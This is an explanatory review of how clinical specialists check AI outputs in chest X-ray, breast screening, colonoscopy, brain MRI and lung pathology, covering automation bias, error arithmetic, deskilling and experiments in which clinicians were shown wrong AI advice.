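# Specialist Validation of AI Outputs in Surgery, Routine Diagnostics and Imaging

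## What it means for a specialist to validate an AI output

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes clinical data, such as an X-ray, a heart tracing or the video from an operation, and produces a result, called the AI output, that somebody may act on. In specialist validation, a clinician qualified in the relevant field reviews the output and accepts, corrects or rejects it before anyone acts on it. Hospitals use such software to read X-rays, sort screening images, draft reports, interpret tests and guide instruments during surgery, and somebody has to decide for each use whether specialist validation is necessary. Much of the vocabulary comes from radiology, the specialty that interprets medical images, so the basic terms are easiest to learn there.

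### One chest X-ray, from exposure to treatment

A general practitioner (GP) in England may send a patient with a persistent cough for a chest X-ray. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a randomised trial that timed the steps following 93,326 such X-rays at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts. AI moved suspicious X-rays up the reporting queue on some days but not others.

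A radiographer takes the picture and can repeat it if it is too poor for the software to interpret. The product under study in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* can assess a film within 30 seconds of exposure, so a person could look at the result while the patient is still in the building. Speed can matter a good deal here. In an earlier study by members of the LungIMPACT team, radiographers who reported films immediately and sent suspicious cases for a same-day CT scan cut the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

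More often the X-ray waits in a queue until a radiologist, or a radiographer trained in reporting, reads it and writes the report. This reading is the main opportunity for specialist validation, because the reader has both the X-ray and the AI output. The median wait in LungIMPACT was 47 hours, or 34 hours on days when AI reordered the queue. The report goes back to the GP, who decides whether to refer the patient. Half of the urgent cancer referrals came within about two weeks of the X-ray. A radiologist then reads the CT scan and a specialist clinic assesses the patient. For patients with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was about 45 days and to treatment about 75. Reordering the queue did not significantly change the timing of any step after the report.

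So several people have to accept a false alarm before it does serious harm, but far fewer are in a position to catch a miss. If the software and the reader both pass a film as normal, nobody has a reason from the X-ray to order a CT scan. Of the 558 patients in the trial who turned out to have lung cancer, 33 had films that both had called normal, and their median time to diagnosis was 177 days. The median was 38 days for the 450 patients whose films both had called abnormal, 50 days for the 22 whose films only the reader had called abnormal, and 106 days for the 53 whose films only the software had called abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, and "abnormal" covered any finding, so the films called abnormal did not necessarily show a visible tumour. Still, the split suggests that validation can fail either when a reader accepts a wrong output or when a reader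 rejects a right one.

### What the software hands over

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts most radiology AI by its output. The categories appear in *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), a letter from the American College of Radiology, the main professional body of US radiologists. Computer-aided detection marks a suspicious place on the image. Computer-aided diagnosis classifies what is there. Computer-aided triage flags images to change the order in which people read them. Other products measure organs or lesions, and newer ones draft the whole report by combining image analysis with text generation. In surgery, the output may be a position on a display or an action that a machine carries out.

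These outputs differ in how much work they take to check, and in whether they can be checked at all. A specialist can check a mark with one look. A draft report contains many separate statements, and the reader has to go back to the image to find anything it leaves out. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, points out that people cannot easily reproduce some quantitative outputs at scale, and that only later clinical data can confirm a risk score. For a quantitative result, a radiologist may only be able to confirm that the image has no artefact that would have affected the calculation.

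### Five ways of combining reader and machine

Specialists can see an AI output at different points in their work. In the most cautious arrangement, the radiologist forms an opinion unaided, then sees the AI result and looks again. The breast screening centre in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* added a formal version of this. Two people read each mammogram, with a third to settle disagreements, and none of them could see the AI result. If they decided not to recall a woman for more tests but the software had flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers examined the case again with the suspicious regions marked.

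Alternatively, the radiologist can see the AI result while reading the images, which radiologists call concurrent use. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several CT studies in which concurrent use took less time than showing the result afterwards, with minimally poorer performance. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes an extreme form of this, first-reader use, in which the software goes through the images first and the radiologist then diagnoses from the candidates it picked out. An abnormality that the software did not mark may then get no human attention.

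AI can also replace a human reader. European breast screening normally relies on double reading, in which two radiologists read the same image. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed studies and found that, in the most common set-up, software replaces one of the two radiologists, and another specialist decides when the remaining radiologist and the software disagree. A simpler version does without that specialist and recalls the woman if either the radiologist or the software marks the image as abnormal. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* also covers a variant in which the software's result counts only when it matches the first reader's decision that no recall is needed. The thoracic and Japanese guides use "second reader" for AI that a radiologist consults after reading the image alone, but from here on it means AI that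 replaces one of two human readers.

Triage sorts cases by AI score, which can determine how soon someone reads an image, who reads it, or whether anyone does. In the breast screening studies that let software clear very-low-risk images, the software removed between 20% and 70% of them from the reading list. For the women whose images were removed, reading is already autonomous, meaning that a result is sent out or acted on without a clinician having examined the case. Such autonomy is usually partial. The prostate MRI system in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* rules out disease only under conservative settings, sends uncertain scans to manual review, and lets users override it.

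### What "a doctor in the loop" can mean

Hospitals and manufacturers often say that a doctor remains in the loop. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, define this fairly strictly as a person reviewing the output and determining whether and how to use it. They use "human-on-the-loop" for cases where the software acts first and staff review its output afterwards, or review only cases that meet some criterion for escalation. The distinction is useful, but human-in-the-loop arrangements still vary a lot.

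Validation is most thorough when the doctor examines the case and reaches her own conclusion before comparing it with the AI's output. This lets her find a nodule that the software never marked. Reviewing the output takes less work, because the doctor starts from the software's mark or draft and checks whether it is right. This catches errors in what the software displays more readily than omissions, and it leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation in place of one's own examination. A doctor can also simply sign the result, which puts her name to it whether she studied it for ten minutes or not at all. Finally, a doctor can be available to override the system, switch it off or take over cases it escalates, while no human looks at the rest.

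Under the definition above, a specialist validates an AI output only by examining the case afresh or reviewing the output. A signature is weak evidence that the specialist did either. Having a specialist available is a different safeguard, which works only if the system escalates the right cases and someone can still undo an error when it is discovered.

Hospital records do not always show which of these happened. Poursoltan and colleagues note that a draft with few edits may have been accurate or may have had too little scrutiny. Disagreement between the software and the staff does not always mean the software was wrong, either. They cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies.

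### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

How much a specialist's check can achieve depends on how often the software is wrong, and on whether it misses disease or reports disease that isn't there. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software labels positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels negative. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

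The counts below come from Woznitza and colleagues, who used expert review as the standard of truth. The last column is calculated from their figures. A nodule is a small spot in the lung that may be cancer. A pneumothorax is air around the lung that makes it collapse.

| Finding | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
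|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 1,306 | 5,783 | 343 | 20,829 | 79% | 78% | 18% |
| Pneumothorax | 11 | 447 | 3 | 27,800 | 79% | 98% | 2% |

The figures cover only the 28,261 films on which the software and the radiology report disagreed about something, so the software's figures for all the films would be different. The software was equally sensitive to nodules and pneumothorax and much more specific for pneumothorax, yet a pneumothorax alert was far less likely to be true because pneumothorax was rare, with 14 cases against 1,649 films with nodules. A specialist who checked every alert would have rejected about four in five for nodules and 98 in 100 for pneumothorax. Brady and colleagues suggest running pneumothorax software only on hospital inpatients, who have the condition more often, so that fewer of the alerts are false.

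Rarity also inflates negative predictive value. A program that called every one of these films clear of pneumothorax would have been right 99.95% of the time and would have found nothing. This matters to the case for leaving normal films unread. *Committee discussion*, on chest X-ray software, is from NICE, the body that advises the NHS in England on which treatments and technologies to use. It cites one study in which software alone had a negative predictive value of 0.97, against 0.94 for clinicians alone. These figures mean little unless we know how many of the films were abnormal and what the missed cases were.

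Measuring the check itself takes two more numbers. The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that the clinician corrects, and the overturn rate is the share of right outputs that the clinician wrongly changes. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A clinician with a correction rate of 60% and an overturn rate of 2% removes 30 errors but adds 19 among the 950 right outputs. The total falls from 50 to 39, a smaller gain than the correction rate alone would suggest.

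### Who counts as a specialist, and what approval leaves open

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, guidance approved by the College's council in 2026 (*First practice parameter for imaging AI*, 2026), gives the clearest definition of who can check an AI output. A "qualified end-user" is a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI, has training in the particular model, and can judge whether its output is valid. Job title matters less than the ability to read the images. NICE treats a reporting radiographer as a proper reader of chest X-rays alongside the radiologist. On the College's definition, a GP who sees an AI mark on a film is not a specialist for this purpose unless she could have read the film herself, and the same applies to a senior surgeon looking at a tissue slide. Specialists must also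 maintain this ability, and Brady and colleagues warn that people who hand a task to software may lose the skill to do it when the software fails.

Validating a device is separate from validating an individual output. Before sale, a manufacturer runs the software on a set of test cases and, where the law requires it, a regulator reviews the results. This testing gives an error rate but cannot identify which future outputs will be wrong. The rate may also differ at a new hospital with different scanners and patients. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a study that compared seven commercial products on about 5,235 primary care chest X-rays from one UK centre and found that sensitivity, specificity and false-positive rates varied substantially. Brady and colleagues describe a breast screening product whose recall rate changed so much after a software update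 that its users had to reset the decision threshold.

For that reason the College recommends local acceptance testing, in which a practice tests the model on its own data against targets set in advance, followed by ongoing monitoring. But in its letter to the FDA, the College relayed its members' concern that small and community practices may lack the means to verify a device and will have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. In those practices, the specialist's review of each result may be the only check that accounts for local conditions.

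### Where people disagree

The American College of Radiology advises that a qualified reader incorporate every AI output into the ordinary report before it is communicated or permanently stored. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) also calls final supervision by a radiologist indispensable. *Balancing Innovation and Control* argues instead for oversight in proportion to the harm a patient could suffer, because human review of every output is not always practical or necessary, though it would keep a human in the loop for diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. Brady and colleagues want more evidence and a longer track record for each further degree of autonomy. The argument for releasing some outputs unchecked begins with normal X-rays. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease,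 so radiologists spend most of their time on normal ones, and the monotony may itself make them miss things. NICE saw ruling out normal X-rays as the most promising use of chest X-ray software, but still restricted the software to research because there was too little evidence. Much of this dispute depends on evidence about how many errors a human check removes, how many it adds, and what happens to patients affected by the errors that remain.

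## Why a clinician who checks an AI output can miss its errors

A specialist who has the image and the training to read it can still fail to catch a wrong AI output. Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits before it became a concern in medicine. By the 1990s, flight computers calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated and detected faults, and pilots could follow them without checking the other instruments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which relying on the computer this way could lead to mistakes. They called such mistakes automation bias, a term medical researchers now use too.

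### Omission and commission errors

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when someone follows the aid without checking other information, or despite contradictory information. A radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a nodule that the software left unmarked, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow on her mammogram.

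Skitka measured both in an experiment with 80 students. In a simplified flying task on a computer, they used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

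Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they did better overall, with about 89% of responses correct compared with 84%, because the aid was usually right. An aid can therefore improve overall performance while making people worse at the cases where it fails. These students were pressing buttons for course credit, so they are a poor guide to how often radiologists would make such errors. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions lowered accuracy even among very experienced readers of mammograms.

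### Why people accept a wrong output

Alberdi and colleagues argue that the word "over-reliance" obscures the differences between several mechanisms, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of them. One mechanism is anchoring, in which people hold on to the first answer they receive despite later evidence. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative case from breast imaging. The software assigns a lesion a low malignancy score. The radiologist has noticed faint spikes at its edge, which can indicate cancer, but she drops her concern and reports the lesion as probably benign. A biopsy later finds an invasive tumour. Skitka treats discounting evidence, as this radiologist did, as a separate explanation from never looking for it. The difference matters because an instruction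 to look at the image again would help only a reader who had not looked properly the first time.

Accepting an output also saves effort. If software has already searched an image, a complete second search can feel like duplicated work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during bowel examinations when software was also looking for growths. The temptation to accept an output without fully checking it probably depends on the type of output. Sánchez suggests that a clinician can check a marked region with little effort by inspecting it, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. None of the studies he reviewed had tested this. Skitka's results also complicate the idea that people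 monitor less to make their job easier. The aided students found the task just as difficult, reported just as much effort and were no better at following the target, so they had stopped monitoring some events without any visible gain elsewhere.

Time pressure makes a shortcut more attractive. In another case from Conti and colleagues, a radiologist in a busy screening session sees that the software found nothing and quickly signs the report as negative. She misses a small spiky mass that the software also missed. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. A hospital that installs software to clear a backlog and then allows less time per case would create these conditions.

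Good software rarely makes errors, and this makes checking it harder. If software is right 99% of the time, a radiologist who checks 50 films a day will meet one error every two days on average, without knowing in advance which film it is on. Most of her checks will only confirm what the software found. Similarly, in Skitka's experiment, students without the aid had to notice all 100 events themselves, while those with it had to rely on their own vigilance for only a few. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of trusting the aid from the effect of rarely needing to look.

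A run of correct outputs builds trust. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, the designers made the system's first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility before wrong ones appeared. Trusting a good record is reasonable, but a clinician sees only a small sample of cases and may never learn the outcome of many of them. The Epic Sepsis Model warns clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before independent researchers evaluated it and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell how often it missed sepsis.

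Trust alone does not explain why clinicians miss errors. Skitka's students thought on average that the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Telling clinicians that a system is fallible may therefore do little to make them check it. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that some may go along with the software because this can seem less risky than having to defend a mistaken decision to overrule it. The problem is also not limited to AI. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert.

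### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians can also err by ignoring software that is right, and false alarms encourage this. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a flight-control task while a cockpit display warned them of conflicting air traffic. As the display gave more false alerts, they complied with it less and performed better on the control task. Ignoring a noisy alarm can be sensible because it frees attention for other work, but it risks missing a true alert. Medical alerts can be false even more often, as with the Epic Sepsis Model, where about 88% of alerts were false.

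Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that some doctors found a polyp detector's sound signal disturbing, and that false markings could be exhausting. They suggest that aversion to the tool may be one reason it did not help their experienced participants.

Doctors may also have rejected good advice in a randomised trial that Sánchez describes. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The median score on a diagnostic reasoning test was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that doctors had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or had asked the model poor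 questions, but they tested neither explanation.

### When a check improves accuracy

Whether a check helps depends on how these opposite faults balance. Let *a* be the software's accuracy, meaning the share of its outputs that are right, *c* the clinician's correction rate and *o* her overturn rate. After the check, the correct results consist of the right outputs she left alone, *a*(1 − *o*), and the wrong outputs she corrected, (1 − *a*)*c*:

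accuracy after the check = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without a check, accuracy is simply *a*. Subtracting *a* from the formula leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *a·o*, so the check improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a·o*. Dividing both sides by *a* gives a ceiling for the overturn rate:

*o* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*

If software is right 95% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a clinician who corrects half of the errors fixes 25. She reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly changes fewer than 25 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 2.6%. If the software is right 99% of the time, she fixes five of ten errors and must wrongly change fewer than five of the 990 correct outputs, or about 0.5%. The table gives this limit for other combinations of software accuracy and share of errors corrected.

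| Software accuracy | Correction rate 20% | Correction rate 50% | Correction rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The more accurate the software, the less often a clinician can wrongly disagree with it before her check lowers the final accuracy. If she accepts every output, *c* and *o* are both zero, and her check takes time without changing the accuracy. If she relies entirely on her own reading, the final accuracy is her own, which is better only if she is more accurate than the software. To be more accurate than both the software alone and her own reading alone, she has to disagree selectively, which requires some way of telling the software's errors from its correct outputs.

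The formula compares a checked output with software acting alone. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the software also needs to know how accurate its clinicians are without it. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time and a clinician working alone is right 90% of the time. When she checks the software's outputs, she corrects 40% of its errors and overturns 2% of its correct outputs. The resulting accuracy is 86.4%, which is higher than the software's alone but lower than hers alone.

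### What the formula leaves out

Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the software misses ten of them and raises 40 false alarms, which makes it 95% accurate. A clinician then dismisses 30 of the false alarms, finds none of the missed patients and wrongly dismisses four true alerts. Errors fall from 50 to 24 and accuracy rises to 97.6%, but the number of missed patients rises from ten to 14. If a miss does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a false alarm, the check does more harm than good. A fairer calculation would use separate correction and overturn rates for positive and negative outputs and weight each error by its consequences.

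The rates also vary with the case and the person. In Skitka's study, students using the aid noticed about 59% of the events it did not flag, but avoided only about 35% of its wrong instructions. One student followed none of the six wrong instructions, while 23% followed all of them. An average correction rate is a poor guide to how a particular radiologist will do on a particular scan.

The clinician's correction rate, *c*, may not stay the same when the software's accuracy, *a*, improves. The errors that remain may be difficult for people to catch too, and clinicians may pay less attention when errors are rare. A correction rate from a study in which one output in five was wrong could therefore greatly overestimate the rate for software that errs once in 100 cases.

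### Loss of skill over months

The correction rate may also fall over time if clinicians get less practice working without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

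Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that installed polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. Once installed, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before installation with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

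Before the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. On days with the software, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before it arrived, but a comparison limited to the later period would suggest that AI had raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may likewise have exaggerated the benefit of such software, if using it had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse at finding adenomas.

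The study does not establish that the software caused the fall. Researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could be responsible. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who commented for the Science Media Centre, suggested that this extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time. However, much of the increase occurred because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for diagnostic patients on the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown less than the number of examinations, but the mix of patients may have changed in ways that the adjustment did not capture. The researchers did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases, and they had no data on how long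 doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test whether they were rushing.

Regression to the mean may also explain the fall. Detection fell at all four centres, but it fell most at the two with the highest starting rates, and an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. It is also unclear how serious the missed growths were. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, although they were too rare for the study to rule out a modest fall.

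Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that people with decades of experience could lose it in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They regard this as unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In a published reply, the Polish team described its work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

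Pedersen and colleagues have since followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had detection software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, with no significant change.

The Norwegian result does not directly contradict the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may disappear once doctors return to working without AI. The Norwegian measure also leaves out small growths, so it could have missed a decline limited to those. Neither study measured how often doctors using the software found growths it had failed to mark, which would be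 the most direct test of their ability to check it.

Trainees face a different risk because they may never acquire the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling" and uses "mis-skilling" for clinicians learning bad habits from wrong outputs. The limited evidence so far is mildly encouraging. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. Adjusted for differences between patients, their unaided performance had neither improved nor worsened, though three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained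 conventionally. They compared only six doctors, so differences in individual ability could account for the result.

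## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong AI advice

A clinician's correction rate is difficult to measure in an ordinary hospital, where errors are rare and nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. Researchers therefore show clinicians outputs known to be wrong and count how many the clinicians fail to correct. A study without wrong outputs cannot measure the rate. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians changed many of their decisions after seeing the software's result, but the software was right about every X-ray, so a physician who accepted every result would have scored perfectly.

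### Mammograms with a pretend AI

Later studies often compare their results with *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues that Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, which run from 1 for a normal result to 5 for a finding that is very likely cancer. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. After the run of ten correct suggestions described earlier, 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

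When the AI suggested the wrong category, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct one for only 19.8% of mammograms, and very experienced radiologists for 45.5%.

The figures do not directly measure harm to patients. For instance, categories 1 and 2 both describe a benign result, so confusing them may not change what happens next. The errors were also chosen for the experiment, and a real product's mistakes may be easier or harder to recognise. No patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers. Still, an effect this large among specialists doing their usual kind of work is hard to dismiss. Sánchez also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI had missed a cancer.

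### False marks on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used real errors made by a commercial product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. On ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless loop or branch as an aneurysm. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In the readings with marks, they had to look at the marks before the original images.

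Three of the readers were trainees with a year or less of experience in brain imaging. Each judged the ten places that the software had falsely marked as aneurysms, making 30 judgements in all. Without the software, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of the 30. With it, they were certain in only seven, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21. Three qualified general radiologists went from 18 certain rejections to 14, a change that could easily be due to chance. Three specialist neuroradiologists made 19 certain rejections both with and without the software.

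The same software also helped the trainees find real aneurysms. They found 69% unaided and all of them with the marks, a gain of about 11 detections out of a possible 36. The scans in the experiment contained 12 aneurysms between them, whereas only about 2% of people have one. In ordinary practice, false marks would therefore be far more common relative to true ones, and the balance between extra detections and extra MRI recommendations would be less favourable than the 11 to 12 seen here.

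The experiment had very few readers, only three at each level of experience. It also concentrated on false alarms, so it measured commission errors and hardly tested what happens when software misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers worried little about missed aneurysms because they assumed the manufacturer had tuned the product to miss as few as possible.

Two of the radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. An unnecessary MRI recommendation is therefore not always a sign of automation bias, although the patient has another scan either way. A radiologist who orders an MRI to protect herself may have examined the original scan properly and reached the right conclusion.

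### Limb X-rays and a weak AI

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. The AI they used had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Each participant received three examinations at random and gave an opinion on the images. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis and percentage confidence. In one case the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

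When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% before they saw its output to 49.4% afterwards, and qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, students' accuracy rose by 13 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by almost 15. Students changed their minds after 33% of verdicts, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers.

These losses are much smaller than the mammography results would suggest. This may be partly because the participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI when its suggestion came before their own judgement. The participants may also have noticed how poor this AI was. During the study, students' average trust in it fell from 4.1 to 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and that of qualified staff fell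 from 3.9 to 3.2.

The experiment has serious weaknesses, however. About 43% of participants looked at the X-rays on a mobile phone and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation. Before they saw any AI output, their answers were right about 52% of the time, little better than guessing. The "before" figures are based on single images and the "after" figures on whole examinations, so some of the change may be due to seeing every view. Rainey and colleagues recruited volunteers at a conference and through social media, and some of their comparisons use only a few dozen answers.

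Unaided participants did better on the X-rays that the AI got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%). People and the AI tended to make mistakes on different X-rays, which is when a human check is most useful.

### Breast cases in which residents followed the AI's plan

An image reader usually has to decide what a finding is and what to do about it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, scored these decisions separately. Twenty doctors training in radiology assessed 15 invented breast cases from written descriptions of the findings, without seeing images. Each description came with an "AI" estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. Half of the estimates across the study were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

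Residents chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 84.0% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Nearly all of the drop occurred among residents in their first three years, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. When the AI gave a misleadingly low or intermediate risk for a cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%, among residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a breast imaging placement.

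The junior residents gave the AI's wrong estimates a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for its correct ones, so they had some sense that the wrong estimates were off but often followed them anyway. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also report that in 19.4% of the cases that residents classified correctly despite a wrong estimate, they changed the management to match the AI. They contrast this with the 4.3% of evaluations in which a resident got the category wrong and the management right, and conclude that advice influences actions more than it influences the reading of findings.

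That contrast cannot be right as it stands. With wrong advice, residents chose the correct management 101 times and the correct category 93 times, so correct management with a wrong category must have been more common than the reverse. The study also did not test the cases without AI, so it is unknown how often residents who classify a lesion correctly would choose the wrong next step without AI advice. The finding that junior residents' management suffered badly is much better supported than the claim that they reached the right classification and then abandoned it.

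### Lung tissue

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists assessed lung tissue samples with and without an AI model called PulmoFoundation. The researchers did not deliberately introduce errors, but the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3%). Accuracy fell with AI in 32 observations, and the researchers attributed 12 of these to a pathologist adopting a wrong prediction.

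Of the AI's 120 errors, 12 led pathologists into mistakes they would not have made unaided. That rate of one in ten is far below the rates for mammograms. The comparison makes the pathologists look somewhat better than they were, because it leaves out AI errors they accepted but would also have made on their own. But this is also a fairer measure of what the AI changed, and it suggests that experiments with hand-picked errors may exaggerate how often a good product misleads specialists.

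### Written cases and a language model

Language models present a different task, because the doctor has to judge an argument in prose. Qazi and colleagues studied this task in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half received sound recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

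Three assessors marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

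These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss may have been larger among the doctors who read the wrong advice.

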